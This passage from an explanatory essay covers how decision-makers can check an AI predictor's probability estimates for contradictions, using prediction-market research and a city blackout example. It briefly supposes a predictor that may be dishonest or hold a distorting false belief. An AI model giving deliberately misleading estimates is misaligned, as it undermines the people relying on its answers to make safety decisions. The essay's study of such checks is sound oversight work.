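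Gebele and colleagues sampled hours from April and May 2026 and found 36 episodes of mispricing in the direction that Polymarket supports and 2,098 in the other. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) reports that the main obstacle to arbitrage in basketball markets was too few shares on offer at the mistaken prices.

Finding contradictions between different platforms takes more work. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price in Prediction Markets*, studied 102,275 events on ten platforms, which form billions of possible pairs. Even after they filtered out most of the pairs, language models had to process about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to find the matches. Prices for matching events typically stayed 2–4% apart, even in the busiest markets. Gebele and Matthes attribute these gaps to the lack of a shared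 way to identify events and the need to tie up money on both platforms until the result.

Some markets that seemed to match had different settlement rules. Two platforms had markets on New York's highest temperature, but one used a weather station in Central Park and the other used LaGuardia Airport. Before the 2024 election, the price of a Trump win differed by about 3 cents between Polymarket and Kalshi, a US exchange. Polymarket's market depended on when news networks called the race, and Kalshi's on who was inaugurated. Someone testing a predictor could make the same mistake and report a contradiction between its answers to two different questions that sound alike.

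Many traders look for contradictions in market prices because they can profit from them, and each profitable trade pushes the prices back towards consistency. A predictor lacks both advantages unless its owners pay people to look for contradictions and then correct what they find. The 2,098 episodes suggest that finding a contradiction doesn't fix it. But a 3-cent gap would rarely have changed a decision about the election, because it matters only to someone whose limit falls between the two prices.

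### What can a decision-maker do?

The city can ask the decisive question, how likely a blackout is, directly and then by month, by district and by cause, and add up each set of answers. This helps if the predictor's answers in at least one set are close to honest. In the case of the old transformer, the engineers' groups add up to 1% at every level above the routes, so the city learns something only if one of its questions singles out that transformer or others like it. A question about equipment more than forty years old might do that.

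One false belief could distort all these answers in the same way, so agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent experts.

If the answers disagree, the city could act on the worst one. This would protect it from any distortion that doesn't affect every answer, but it would also refuse some safe actions, because the highest of several noisy answers tends to be too high. The table shows how often an honest predictor's noise would push an answer above the 2% limit when the true probability is below it. These rates are calculated for independent errors, using the amounts of noise that Potash measured for two models on other questions.

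| True probability and model | One answer | Worst of ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, GPT-6.1 Sol | less than 0.01% | 0.05% |
| 1.5%, GPT-6.1 Sol | 5% | 41% |
| 1%, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16% | 83% |
| 1.5%, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34% | 98% |

When the model is consistent and the risk is well below the limit, asking ten times adds almost no refused actions. But a noisy model would lead the city to make the repairs nearly every time, so the city might as well not consult it.

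A less drastic rule is to weigh the answers by how likely each is to be right. Suppose one way of asking gives a 1% chance of a blackout and another gives 5%. If repairs cost $1 million and a blackout costs $50 million, the city should make the repairs if the overall chance of a blackout is at least 2%. That is the case if the city thinks the 5% answer has at least a one in four chance of being right. Acting on the worst answer amounts to treating the 5% answer as certainly right, which makes more sense when the harm is irreversible or the predictor may be dishonest than for routine maintenance.

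The city can also distrust conclusions that depend on a long chain of exact steps. If a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps, each 99% likely to be right, there is only a 37% chance that all of them are right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should be suspicious of any argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise claims, and their protocol accepts an argument only if it is stable.

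Sports betting shows how a whole can be wrong even when each part looks right. A parlay is a bet that pays only if several other bets all win. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) found from data on 23 million Kalshi trades that parlays across different games cost more than the product of the prices of the separate bets, and that the excess grew with the number of bets. Because the excess remained even when the separate prices were almost perfectly calibrated, Moshrefi attributes it to a markup on the parlay itself, which a check of only the separate bets would miss.

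A strict rule of distrusting long chains of reasoning would reject many safe plans, because the conclusion that a plan is safe usually depends on many things going right, while a single failure may be enough to conclude that it is dangerous. Computer-checked proofs are an exception to this distrust, since each step is exact.

Engineers can often modify a physical system so that an error about one part is less likely to change the conclusion. If the city installed a backup that took over 19 times out of 20 when the old transformer failed, the transformer's share of the risk would fall from 4% to 0.2%, and the correct total would be 1.2%. The predictor's contradiction could then no longer cause a wrong decision under the 2% rule, even if nobody found it. But a city that doesn't know which transformer is dangerous would have to pay for backups in many places.

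All these precautions assume that refusing to act is safe. Bengio and colleagues assume the same about withholding an answer, and say that cases where withholding is itself risky need a separate analysis. For example, if a city refuses to restart a power station after a winter storm because one estimate out of ten is alarming, people spend another night without heating.
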